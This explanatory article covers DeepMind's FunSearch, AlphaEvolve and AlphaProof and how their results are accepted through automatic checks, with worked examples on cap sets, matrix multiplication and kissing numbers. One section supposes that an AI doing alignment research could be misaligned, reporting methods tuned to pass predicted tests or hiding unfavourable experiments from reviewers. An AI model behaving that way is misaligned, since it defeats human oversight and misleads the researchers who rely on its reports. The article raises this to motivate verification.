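# FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and AlphaProof: machine discoveries accepted through automatic checking, and whether alignment research can work the same way

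## Accepting a result without trusting the system that produced it

FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced between December 2023 and May 2025, are AI systems that search for solutions to problems in mathematics and computer science. Each combines a language model, whose proposals are often wrong, with a conventional program that tests every proposal. Mathematicians could accept the results without trusting the model, because anyone who doubted a result could run the test again. AI agents now carry out some alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, but it is much less clear how anyone could accept their results without trusting the agents.

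### Why fluent output can be false

A large language model is a program with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Its developers set those numbers by having the program predict the next word across an enormous quantity of text. The trained model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next word, picking one, appending it and repeating. Later stages of training turn this text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. The first stage rewards likely text, which is often true but can be false.

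Language models can produce plausible falsehoods, called hallucinations, and they do so most visibly when asked for isolated facts. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced three different dates, all wrong.

The same group later gave a mathematical account of where they come from. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compare writing with a simpler task, sorting texts into valid ones and errors. Their test pile is half valid texts and half errors picked at random. Any language model can do the sorting: count a text as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. The theorem then says that a model which sorts badly must also write badly:

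error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous texts. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the text it learned from, and ordinary training tends to make it small. For birthdays |V|/|E| is small too, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If a birthday never occurs in the training text, no pattern lets the model work it out, so the sorting error is large and the writing error must be too. The authors calculate that, in a simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text occur there exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even when the training text contains no errors. Capital cities come up often, and models seldom get them wrong.

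This result covers only the first stage of training. Later stages reduce the errors, and Kalai and colleagues say that some persist partly because of how tests are scored. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly everything and got more than three quarters wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

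Those models are old now, and some of the problems have gone. Vladimir Gubailovsky's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, in the Russian magazine TechInsider, reports that Stanford researchers found the newest models hardly ever invent references but flatter users more than earlier ones did. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Many of the answers were accurate, but others presented outdated rules or figures as current.

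A lower error rate helps less with a claimed discovery than with a fact that can be looked up. A false proof can read as smoothly as a correct one, and no reference work contains the answer to an unsolved problem. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), the paper on AlphaProof, describes the usual ways of checking a model's informal mathematics. One can compare the model's final answer with a known solution, or have another system, itself not fully trustworthy, compare the model's steps with a reference proof. Both methods require somebody to have solved the problem already.

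### An unreliable proposer and a reliable check

For some problems, researchers can accept a model's results without trusting the model. The model can propose anything, and researchers run every proposal through a check that does not depend on the model and discard those that fail. A bad proposal then wastes only some computing time. A model that is wrong 999 times in 1,000 can still be useful, provided that the check is quick to run and rejects the 999 wrong proposals.

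This arrangement suits problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) give NP-complete optimization problems as a large family of examples. A computer can measure the quality of a proposed solution in time that grows moderately with the size of the problem, but most computer scientists believe that no method can find the best solution comparably fast.

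A sudoku works the same way. The solver fills in a partly completed nine-by-nine grid so that every row, column and three-by-three box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. A hard one can take an hour to solve, but checking a filled-in grid takes a minute or two. The checker goes through the 27 rows, columns and boxes, then compares the grid with the printed digits. It makes no difference whether the grid came from a champion, a child who guessed, or someone known to lie.

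The filled-in grid is a **certificate** for the claim that the puzzle has a solution. A certificate is an object that lets anyone confirm a claim with a short computation, no matter who produced the certificate.

An **evaluator** is a program that checks a proposed solution by running or inspecting it, then returns a score or rejects it. A sudoku evaluator might only accept or reject a grid, or it might count how many of the 27 rows, columns and boxes are correct. Someone who wants a finished puzzle has no use for the count, but it can greatly help a search program, which needs a way to compare failed attempts.

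**Soundness** means that whatever a check accepts is true. If the programmer forgets the last step, the comparison with the printed digits, the program will accept any properly filled grid, including the solution to yesterday's puzzle. The check is then unsound, because the claim was about today's puzzle. A sound check may still reject correct solutions, and even a program that rejects every grid is sound. Soundness also doesn't tell us anything about solutions nobody has submitted, so a year of failed attempts does not show that a puzzle has no solution.

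Some claims need a different kind of evidence. A filled-in grid shows that a sudoku has a solution, but we can use a list of deductions to show that the solution is the only one. The first deduction might be that a certain cell must hold a 7 because its row, column and box already contain the other eight digits. The list continues until every cell is filled. If each step is valid, no other grid is possible. A **proof checker** is a program that checks arguments like this when they are written as formal proofs, in a language exact enough for a computer to read. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of the checker's logic.

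In each of these cases, we still have to trust that someone copied the puzzle correctly and programmed the right rules, and that the computer works. But these things are much easier to check than the inner workings of a language model, and a skeptic can write a second checker from scratch in an afternoon.

### The three systems

FunSearch came first, in December 2023. The user supplies an evaluator, a starting program that may be trivial, and usually a skeleton of code around the part to be invented. A language model with no special training for the task receives two of the better programs found so far and writes a new one. The evaluator runs the new program, discards it if it takes too long or produces something invalid, and otherwise records its score. Romera-Paredes and colleagues report repeating this on the order of a million times. The result is a short program that constructs the solution.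 In the best-known case, the solution was a cap set, a collection of points in a high-dimensional grid with no three in a line, that was larger than any known before.

AlphaEvolve, from May 2025, is the successor to FunSearch. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe a system in which several language models edit programs hundreds of lines long, whereas FunSearch worked on 10 to 20 lines. The user again writes the evaluator, which returns one or more numbers to maximize. The evaluator can run for hours on specialized chips, while FunSearch's had to finish within about 20 minutes on one ordinary processor. This greatly widens the range of usable checks. An evaluator can test a mathematical object against its definition, or it can train a machine-learning model and measure how well it performs. These two kinds of score support different kinds of claim. AlphaEvolve has produced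 new mathematical constructions and improvements to Google's own data centers. Google now documents it as a cloud product, and the customer still specifies the metrics, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve*.

Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof in July 2024 and published the method in November 2025. AlphaProof takes a formal statement, which is a mathematical claim written in the language Lean, and produces a formal proof or disproof of it. A neural network suggests the next step, a search program tries out sequences of steps, and the network learns from the attempts that succeed. Lean also checks the proof. It assembles the steps into one complete record of the argument, and a small core program, the kernel, checks whether that record is valid. According to Hubert and colleagues, the soundness of the whole process rests on this kernel. AlphaProof solved three of the six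 problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The contest sets its problems in ordinary language, and people translated them into formal language by hand, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024).

### An AI researcher that may itself be misaligned

Alignment research is the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to find out whether they do. It deals with failures such as deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safeguards). The work includes inventing training methods, testing finished models and studying what goes on inside them.

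The case for handing some alignment research to AI is mostly about time. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the field has far more promising directions than people to pursue them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, adds that AI is beginning to build AI, and that safety research will fall behind if it moves at human speed. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes an experiment in which AI agents working on a training problem did much better than two human researchers had done in a week.

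An AI system that does alignment research may itself be misaligned. Suppose it reports a training method that makes its successor honest. The report is valuable if the system is well aligned and competent, but a misaligned system could describe a method that looks good in every test it predicts people will run, or leave out the one experiment that came out badly. Whether the system is aligned is itself an alignment question, and its developers can hardly settle it by asking the same system.

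This is worse than hallucination. When a source's errors don't depend on who is looking, reviewers can check one result in ten and estimate how many of the others are wrong. But a source that prefers some errors to others, and can predict which results reviewers will check, can put its errors elsewhere and make the estimate very unreliable. Human science faces the same danger from fraud and relies partly on reputations, careers and the threat of exposure to limit it. It is doubtful how well these would work on an AI system.

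A sound check rejects every false claim, including those designed to mislead, so relying on it requires no assumption about the motives of the system being checked. A correctly solved sudoku, for example, is correct even if a hostile system produced it. Such a system can still do harm by withholding better ideas or by supplying true results that serve its own purposes.

If an AI's alignment research could be checked the way a cap set or a proof is checked, would it still be necessary to trust the AI?

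Almost by definition, researchers can accept an alignment result without trusting the system that produced it if the result comes with a certificate they can check. It is uncertain how much of alignment research could ever take that form. A computer can check that a set of points contains no three in a line by going through a finite list. By contrast, the claim that a model will not deceive its users covers an open-ended range of situations, most of which nobody has written down, and it is hard to say what could serve as a certificate for it. Researchers have built benchmarks and auditing tools that measure common failures, which gives them at least something to score against, but Anthropic also calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging".

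The other uncertainty is whether the people who write the check have specified what they want. No proof checker can verify that a formal statement captures what a mathematician had in mind, and no evaluator can verify that its own score measures the right thing. In the sudoku example, one forgotten comparison made the check worthless, even though everyone agrees on the rules of sudoku. Novikov and colleagues write that the human defines the "What?" and AlphaEvolve figures out the "How?" The "what" for a cap set fits in one line of mathematics, but nobody yet has a definition of an honest or well-intentioned AI system that a program could apply.

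## Results that can be checked directly: FunSearch and the cap set problem

FunSearch's best-known result is a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid. Anyone who has the list of points can check the result with a short program in about a second.

### What a cap set is and how to check one

Each point of the grid is a list of digits, each 0, 1 or 2. The grid has nine points in dimension 2, from (0,0) to (2,2), and 3ⁿ points in dimension n. Three different points lie on a line if, in every coordinate, their digits are all equal or all different, or equivalently, add up to a multiple of 3. Lines can wrap around the edge of the grid, so (0,1), (1,2) and (2,0) form a line. A **cap set** is a collection of points that contains no line, and the cap set problem is to find how large one can be. In the card game Set, each card is a point in dimension 4, a "set" is a line, and the largest collection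 of cards without a "set" has 20 cards.

Any two points determine the third point on their line, because in each coordinate only one digit brings the sum to a multiple of 3. To check a set, go through all the pairs, work out the third point for each, and look for it in the set. The four points (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) make six pairs:

| Pair | Third point on the line | In the set? |
|---|---|---|
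| (0,0) and (0,1) | (0,2) | No |
| (0,0) and (1,0) | (2,0) | No |
| (0,0) and (1,1) | (2,2) | No |
| (0,1) and (1,0) | (2,2) | No |
| (0,1) and (1,1) | (2,1) | No |
| (1,0) and (1,1) | (1,2) | No |

None of the third points belongs to the set, so it is a cap set.

The check in dimension 8 works the same way but takes longer. The 512 points make 512 × 511 / 2 = 130,816 pairs. For each pair, a program computes the eight digits of the third point and confirms that this point is not in the set. Finding the set is harder. The grid has 6,561 points, and *X-evolve* (2025), which describes a later search system, puts the number of ways to choose 512 of them at about 10⁷⁷⁹.

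### How FunSearch searches

Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote most of the program by hand, and the language model did not change that part. Their `evaluate` function tests whether a set of points is a cap set, and returns the number of points if it is and no score otherwise. Their skeleton builds the set by sorting all the points by priority, then going down the list and adding each point unless it would complete a line with two points already chosen.

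The model writes only the `priority` function, which takes a point and returns a number. The search starts from a version that returns zero for every point. The skeleton skips any point that would complete a line, so even a poor priority function produces a valid cap set, though a small one. In his lecture slides *FunSearch* (2026), Omar Fawzi, one of the system's designers, gives this guarantee as a reason for using the skeleton.

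For each prompt, FunSearch picks two earlier priority functions from its database, favoring high scores and short code. It puts the lower-scoring one first, names them `priority_v0` and `priority_v1`, and adds the opening line of a function called `priority_v2`, which the model completes. For cap sets, the complete program may run for at most 30 seconds and use at most two gigabytes of memory. FunSearch stores the program with its score only if the program stays within these limits and produces valid output.

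A search like this can easily get stuck producing thousands of small variations on one mediocre idea. FunSearch therefore keeps ten separate populations of programs, called islands. Both programs in a prompt come from the same island, and FunSearch adds the new program to that island. Every four hours, it clears the five islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with the best program from one of the other five.

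The model was Codey, a Google model for writing code. It was frozen, meaning its adjustable numbers stayed the same throughout, so the improvement came from the growing stock of programs in the database. The supplement to the paper by Romera-Paredes and colleagues describes tests on a related problem in which the researchers removed parts of the system. The complete system found the full solution in two of five runs. Without the skeleton, the evolution or the islands, it found the full solution in none of five runs. When the researchers replaced the language model with random edits to the code, the system did worse, even after 50 million programs, though better than they had expected.

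### What the 512 points prove

Before FunSearch, the largest known cap set in dimension 8 had 496 points. FunSearch found one with 512 points, but in only 4 of 140 runs. That success rate matters to someone planning another search, but it doesn't affect whether the result is correct, since one valid set is enough to show that 512 points are possible.

The 512 points prove that dimension 8 contains a cap set of at least this size. *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) says that a finite calculation can settle whether a particular set is a cap set. Proving that no cap set in dimension 8 has 513 points is much harder, because it requires showing that every set of 513 points contains a line, and no list of points can show that.

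In the dimension 2 example, the third points in the table cover all five unused points of the grid, so adding any of them would complete a line. This doesn't prove that four points is the maximum, because a different set might have five. To rule that out, we have to check all 126 ways of choosing five points from nine, and each contains a line. In dimension 8 there are far too many sets to check this way. Mathematicians know the exact maximum only up to dimension 6, where it is 112. *Large caps in $\mathbb{F}_3^9$ and $\mathbb{F}_3^{11}$* (Holden, 2026) still lists 512 as the best known size in dimension 8.

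Failed searches are weak evidence here too. At FunSearch's success rate, a team that stopped after 20 runs would more likely than not have missed the 512-point set.

The certificate also does not explain why the set works. Romera-Paredes and colleagues made some progress on this by reading the code and the list of points. They noticed that the first 128 points contained no zeros, and that the priority function compared digits in mirrored positions. From this they wrote a shorter description of the set, which resembled the 112-point set that Raymond Hill had constructed in dimension 6 decades earlier.

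In November 2026 Holden, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, published a general way to lift a cap set into a space with two more dimensions. If the original set has s points, and a certain reflection leaves c of them in place, the new set has 4(s + c) points. Hill's set has s = 112 and c = 16, so the new set has 512 points, and it is equivalent to FunSearch's set. The same method turns a 236-point set from 1994 into one with 1,104 points in dimension 9, where the previous record was 1,082. Holden proves that the lift never creates a line, which explains why the 512-point set is a cap set. Previously this had only been checked.

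### The growth rate, and a symmetry that people noticed

Mathematicians also want to know how fast the maximum size of a cap set grows with the dimension. If cₙ is the size of the largest cap set in dimension n, the capacity C is the least upper bound of cₙ^(1/n) over all n, and cₙ grows roughly like Cⁿ. Any cap set gives a lower bound on C. The 512-point set gives 512^(1/8), or about 2.181, which is weaker than the bound of 2.2180 that Fred Tyrrell obtained in 2022.

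To improve on Tyrrell's bound, Romera-Paredes and colleagues searched for **admissible sets**, which are recipes for combining small cap sets into large ones in high dimensions. An admissible set of the kind they used consists of lists of 0s, 1s and 2s that satisfy three conditions:

1. Every list has the same number of nonzero entries.
2. No two lists have their nonzero entries in exactly the same places.
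3. For any three lists, there is a position where their entries are 0, 1 and 2, or two 0s and a 1, or two 0s and a 2.

A computer can check all of this directly. The step from an admissible set to a bound on C relies on a construction by the mathematician Yves Edel, so the evidence for the bound is a checked object and a theorem that people had proved.

FunSearch first found an admissible set of 792 lists, each with 12 entries, which raised the bound to 2.2184. The researchers then ran it again, hoping for a program they could understand more easily. They changed the score to favor priority functions whose top choices the skeleton rarely had to reject. The new code treated the 12 positions as four groups of three. This suggested that rotating the three entries within any group would leave the set unchanged, and a direct check confirmed it. Fewer than 1% of admissible sets of this type and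 size have that symmetry.

The researchers guessed that larger symmetric sets might exist and rewrote the skeleton to search only for those. This left far fewer candidates, so the search could go to higher dimensions. It found a set of 237,984 lists with 24 entries each, which raised the lower bound to 2.2202. This was the largest improvement in 20 years, though still far below the upper bound of about 2.756. Finding the set required the researchers' judgment, but accepting it didn't depend on whether they had guessed well. If large symmetric sets had not existed, the search would have found nothing useful.

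Later work has improved the lower bound, though the earlier results are still true. *X-evolve* reached 2.2203 with a still larger admissible set. ZeHua Lu's *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets* (2026) proves a bound of more than 2.2292 with a new recursive construction, a much larger improvement than FunSearch's.

### Bin packing: exact scores on a sample

The FunSearch paper also reports a different kind of result, for online bin packing. In this problem, items of various sizes arrive one at a time, and each must go into a bin straight away. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. One common rule, best fit, puts each item into the fullest bin that still has room for it. Another, first fit, uses the first bin with enough room. FunSearch evolved a function that scores the available bins, and the item goes into the bin with the highest score.

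Romera-Paredes and colleagues evolved one function on 20 lists of 120 items, whose sizes were spread evenly from 20 to 100, to be packed into bins of capacity 150. They evolved another on five lists of 5,000 items whose sizes followed a Weibull distribution, a bell-like curve common in scheduling problems. They then tested both functions on new lists. The table shows the percentage by which the number of bins used exceeded a lower bound on the number any packing would need.

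| Test lists | First fit | Best fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread, 120 items | 6.42% | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| Even spread, 1,000 items | 5.23% | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| Weibull, 5,000 items | 4.23% | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| Weibull, 100,000 items | 4.00% | 3.79% | 0.03% |

The evaluator confirms that no bin overflows and counts the bins, so every number here is exact and repeatable. But someone who adopts the function cares about lists that nobody has tried yet, and the scores are only a sample of how it might perform on those. The new test lists came from the same distributions as the training lists, so they provide good evidence of how the function performs on those distributions but poor evidence of how it performs on others.

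Sim, Renau and Hart (2025), in *Beyond the Hype*, tested the functions much more widely, on 6,064 lists from 12 collections. Best fit came first of the ten methods they compared. FunSearch's Weibull function came last, using on average 113.21% more bins than the lower bound, against 5.85% for best fit. It was the worst method on every collection, including one with Weibull sizes but different parameters. The function evolved on evenly spread sizes came second overall. Sim and colleagues also reran the original kinds of test and found the same large advantages, so the published figures were right, but those advantages did not carry over to the wider set of lists.

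Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, worked out why the functions succeed where they do. When almost no item is smaller than 20, a bin with 15 units left can almost never take another item, so it is better to put an item into a bin only if it leaves almost no space or plenty of it. They turned this into a rule with two thresholds, which they could tune on a laptop in a few minutes. The rule outperformed FunSearch's functions by 0.71% and 0.12% on the distributions used to produce them. They also found that FunSearch's function for evenly spread sizes does worse than best fit when a list has fewer than about 90 items.

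Herrmann and Pallez dispute that the bin-packing result is a "mathematical discovery", partly because they could find no earlier work on these distributions. Beating best fit there may have been easy for anyone who tried. They concede that knowing a better rule existed may have helped them find theirs. The criticism seems fair for bin packing, but it doesn't apply to cap sets, where mathematicians had been trying to beat the old records for years.

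Poor generalization is also common in FunSearch's mathematical work. *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* (2026), which used FunSearch on a problem about permutations, reports that programs evolved on particular instances tend not to work well on others. This doesn't affect the 512-point set, which would still contain no line even if the priority function were useless in every other dimension.

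### Certificates before language models

Computer scientists were writing programs that return certificates long before today's language models. Ordinary software also makes mistakes, and in the late 1980s Manuel Blum and others began to study how to check a program's answers without trusting the program. A **certifying algorithm** returns a certificate with each answer, and a much simpler program uses the certificate to check the answer.

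Some optimization problems have short certificates proving that an answer is the best possible. For example, the greatest common divisor of 15 and 21 is 3, and the certificate is the equation 3 = 3 × 15 − 2 × 21. Both numbers are divisible by 3. Any number that divides both also divides the right-hand side of the equation, so it must divide 3 and cannot be larger than 3. Nobody has found a short certificate of optimality for cap sets in dimension 8.

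George Necula and Peter Lee applied a similar idea to programs from untrusted sources in 1996, under the name **proof-carrying code**. The owner of a computer publishes safety rules, such as which parts of memory a program may read. The supplier sends the program with a formal proof that it follows the rules. The receiving computer works out from the program what needs proving, then runs a small proof checker. If someone tampers with the program on the way, either the proof fails or the altered program still follows the rules. The guarantee covers only the published rules, so a program can respect every limit on memory and still compute the wrong answer.

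### Two cases from autumn 2026

RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its two prime factors. In 1991 the company RSA Security published a list of such numbers as a challenge. On September 3, 2026, Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit number that he said divides RSA-260, a 260-digit number on the list. Anyone could check this with one division.

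It was unclear for some time how Lu had found the factors, but they could be accepted without knowing this. According to Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*, Lu credited "good old paper and pencil", probably as a joke, and the work seemed not to have involved AI. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026) later reported that Lu had used Cognition's coding agent, Devin, and that Stephen Weis of Anthropic had factored a still larger number with Claude's help.

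The other case concerned the history of a few standard elliptic curves, mathematical objects that much of modern cryptography uses to sign and encrypt messages. In the late 1990s, the US National Security Agency supplied "seed" numbers for these curves without explaining where the seeds came from. The curves were produced by hashing the seeds with a function that scrambles its input and is impractical to reverse. Some people suspected that the agency had tried many seeds until one produced a curve with a secret weakness. Valsorda, in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, repeats a rumor that the seeds were themselves hashes of English sentences, and offers a reward for finding the sentences. Jerry Solinas, who had chosen them, had died earlier in 2023. Schneier on Security's *Bounty to Recover NIST’s Elliptic Curve Seeds* (2023) predicted that finding them would severely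 undermine the theory that the curves were malicious.

Anthropic announced in October 2026, in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*, that one of its models had found where the seeds came from in under half an hour. They came from an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock, not from sentences. This can be checked by starting the generator at the same value and comparing its output with the published seeds. Valsorda reproduced the result. Each seed is 160 bits long, so a wrong explanation would have practically no chance of matching by accident.

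The match is very strong evidence about where the seeds came from, but weaker evidence about what the agency intended. Someone could have run the generator at many different times and kept the seeds they liked best. That seems much less plausible than the old suspicion, because choosing a time gives far fewer options than choosing all 160 digits freely.

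## Exact scores and measured scores: AlphaEvolve

FunSearch's 512 points proved a claim that no later test can overturn, while its bin-packing functions did well on some lists and badly on others. AlphaEvolve's scores divide in the same way. Some are **exact**, meaning that a finite, repeatable calculation on the object it found proves the claim. Others are **measured**, meaning that they record how a program performed in particular trials, and people have to judge how well it will do elsewhere.

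### What changed from FunSearch

AlphaEvolve keeps FunSearch's loop of proposing, scoring and storing programs, but Novikov and colleagues expanded almost every part of it. In FunSearch the model wrote one function, whereas AlphaEvolve's users can mark several blocks of a file, in any programming language, for the model to improve. The rest of the file serves as the skeleton. The model usually returns a list of edits, each with a passage to find and its replacement.

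FunSearch used a small model and gained nothing from larger ones. AlphaEvolve combines two general-purpose models. Gemini 2.0 Flash quickly produces many proposals, and Gemini 2.0 Pro produces fewer but better ones. Their prompt includes several earlier programs with their scores, and it can also include equations or whole research papers. Because the proposals are better, AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples where FunSearch needed millions, so it can use far more computing to evaluate each one, up to about 100 hours. The evaluator can start with easy tests and drop any program that fails them.

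Novikov and colleagues found that scoring programs on several measures often helped even when they cared about only one, perhaps because programs that excel in different ways give the model more varied examples. Users can also have a language model grade qualities that are hard to define in code, such as simplicity. Such a grade may help steer the search, but anyone who accepted a result because of it would again be trusting a model.

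### Programs that search, and programs for every size

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, describe two ways of using AlphaEvolve in mathematics. They devised the first, search mode, because a call to a language model is slow and expensive, while testing one mathematical object often takes very little computation.

In search mode, AlphaEvolve evolves programs that search for an object instead of programs that build one. Each program gets the best object found so far and a fixed time, perhaps 100 seconds, to improve it. The program is then scored on the best object it finds. A single call to the model can therefore start a search through millions of candidates. Programs that make large, rough improvements tend to score best early on, and programs that make fine adjustments score best later. The final object may come from a chain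 of very different programs that are hard to interpret, but it is no harder to check, because the evaluator tests only the object.

In generalizer mode, AlphaEvolve looks for one program that solves a problem for every size n. The evaluator runs the program on a range of sizes and averages the results. Even if each result is exact, the evaluator tests only some of the infinitely many sizes, so a high average doesn't prove that the program always works. Georgiev and colleagues found that programs generalized better when they showed AlphaEvolve earlier solutions only for small n.

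### Multiplying matrices with 48 multiplications

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. The usual way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices takes eight multiplications, two for each of the four entries of the answer. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way that takes seven. His method multiplies sums and differences of entries, then combines the products so that the unwanted parts cancel.

The upper right entry of the answer should be a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, where the a's are entries of the first matrix and the b's are entries of the second. Strassen's method obtains it by adding two of the seven products:

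m₃ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂)

m₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂

There are 16 ways to pair an entry of the first matrix with an entry of the second. To check the method, expand the two products and compare how often each pair occurs with how often it should:

| Pair | In m₃ | In m₅ | Sum | Required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁₁b₁₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| a₁₁b₂₂ | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a₁₂b₂₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Each of the other 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

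The other three entries of the answer need the same check, which makes 64 comparisons in all. If all 64 match, the method is correct for every pair of 2 × 2 matrices. This finite check covers infinitely many pairs because the comparisons involve only the coefficients.

For a method with R multiplications, the check is the equation

Σᵣ uᵣ(i) · vᵣ(j) · wᵣ(k) = T(i, j, k)

for every i, j and k, where r runs from 1 to R. Here uᵣ(i) is the coefficient of the first matrix's i-th entry in multiplication r, and vᵣ(j) is the same for the second matrix. The number wᵣ(k) is the coefficient of product r in the k-th entry of the answer. T(i, j, k) is 1 if that entry should contain the product of entries i and j, and 0 otherwise. Mathematicians call a three-dimensional table like T a tensor. For 2 × 2 matrices it has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 entries, and for 4 × 4 matrices it has 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096.

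Strassen's method can multiply two 4 × 4 matrices if we treat each as a 2 × 2 matrix of blocks and apply the method twice, which takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. Applying it more times extends the saving to much larger matrices. For 56 years nobody found a method with fewer than 49 multiplications that worked for ordinary numbers and could be repeated in this way. AlphaEvolve found one with 48, which uses some complex coefficients but also works for matrices of real numbers.

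The program that AlphaEvolve evolved starts from random coefficients and gradually adjusts them until the two sides of the equation nearly agree. This produces numbers like 0.4998, which are too imprecise to prove that the method is correct. The evaluator therefore rounds every coefficient to the nearest integer or half-integer, after which each of the 4,096 equations either holds exactly or fails. AlphaEvolve reached this program through 15 rounds of changes, and one change added a penalty for coefficients far from an integer or half-integer.

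Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on 54 combinations of matrix sizes. It beat the best known method for 14, matched it for 38 and fell short for two. None of these results shows that fewer multiplications are impossible. Even for 3 × 3 matrices, where the best method they list uses 23 multiplications, nobody has determined the minimum.

Other researchers soon improved the 4 × 4 method without reducing its 48 multiplications. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) gives a version that avoids complex numbers. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) gives one that uses 204 additions, subtractions and scalings and works in any number system that allows halving.

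### Spheres in 11 dimensions

The kissing number of a space is the largest number of spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. Six coins fit around a coin, and 12 balls fit around a ball. Mathematicians know the exact number only in dimensions 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 24 (Cohn and Li, 2024, *Improved Kissing Numbers in Seventeen Through Twenty-One Dimensions*). In dimension 11 the record was 592 until AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593.

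Two spheres that touch the central one don't overlap if their directions from the center are at least 60 degrees apart. A computer working with rounded decimals could miss a very small overlap. AlphaEvolve's certificate avoids this by using 593 points with integer coordinates. Any two of them must be at least as far apart as the farthest point is from the origin.

This is enough because any two of the points form a triangle with the origin in which the side between the points is at least as long as the other two sides. The angle opposite that side, at the origin, is therefore the largest in the triangle and must be at least 60 degrees. The points thus give 593 directions in which spheres can sit. A program can compare the squares of the distances, which are integers, for all 175,528 pairs without rounding.

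In two dimensions, the points (1,0), (0,1), (−1,0) and (0,−1) pass this test, since each is at distance 1 from the origin and no two are closer than √2. This proves that at least four coins fit around a coin. The test is sound, but it can't confirm the true answer of six, because six integer points could pass only by forming a regular hexagon, and the integer grid doesn't contain one.

For the search itself, Georgiev and colleagues used a different score: they added up the overlaps between all pairs of spheres and had AlphaEvolve reduce the total. This total guides the search better than a verdict of valid or invalid because it can shrink gradually, but even a total below 10⁻²⁰ proves nothing without a further mathematical argument. A faulty final test could let a false record through, while a poorly chosen search score just wastes computing time.

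The record of 593 lasted less than a year. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes EinsteinArena, a public platform where AI agents post solutions to open problems and build on one another's work. One agent started from another's nearly valid arrangement of 594 spheres and reduced its overlap score from about 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁵⁰. It then found that almost all the products used to calculate the angles were close to simple integers, and rounded them to get an exact arrangement. Agents later extended this to 604. Cohn and Li's updated table gives 604 as the best lower bound and 868 as the best upper bound, so the true number could still be much larger. *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that another system of AI agents set records in 19 higher dimensions,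 again with certificates that others can check.

### Measured gains at Google

Google's data centers use a system called Borg to assign computing jobs to machines. Each job needs some processor capacity and some memory. If a machine runs out of memory first, its spare processor capacity goes to waste. Assigning the jobs is a form of bin packing in which every item has two sizes.

AlphaEvolve evolved a short function for ranking the machines that could take a job. If the job would use a fraction c of a machine's free processor capacity and a fraction m of its free memory, the machine's score is

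−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

The sum of the last two terms is smallest when c equals m, so the function favors machines where the job would use up both resources evenly.

Novikov and colleagues scored the candidate functions in a simulator built from records of past workloads. They then tested the best one on recent workloads not used in the search, and it beat the function already in service. After Google deployed it everywhere, measurements showed that it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. This figure is the strongest evidence because it comes from the real system instead of a simulator. FunSearch's bin-packing functions often failed on unfamiliar lists, but this function only has to suit Google's own jobs. If those jobs change, the 0.7% may also change.

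Borg's design guarantees one thing without any measurement. The function ranks only machines that Borg has already found able to run the job, so even a terrible ranking cannot put a job where it doesn't fit. FunSearch's skeleton gave a similar guarantee for cap sets. Google's engineers dealt with correctness separately from speed in their other projects too:

| What AlphaEvolve changed | Reported gain | Why Google could rely on the result being correct |
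|---|---|---|
| How a program used to train Gemini divides large matrix multiplications into blocks | 23% faster on average, and 1% less total training time | The choice of blocks does not change the mathematical operation |
| Code for attention, a central operation in language models, in one configuration | 32% faster, and 15% faster for the steps before and after it | Tests on random inputs during the search, then confirmation by experts for all possible inputs |
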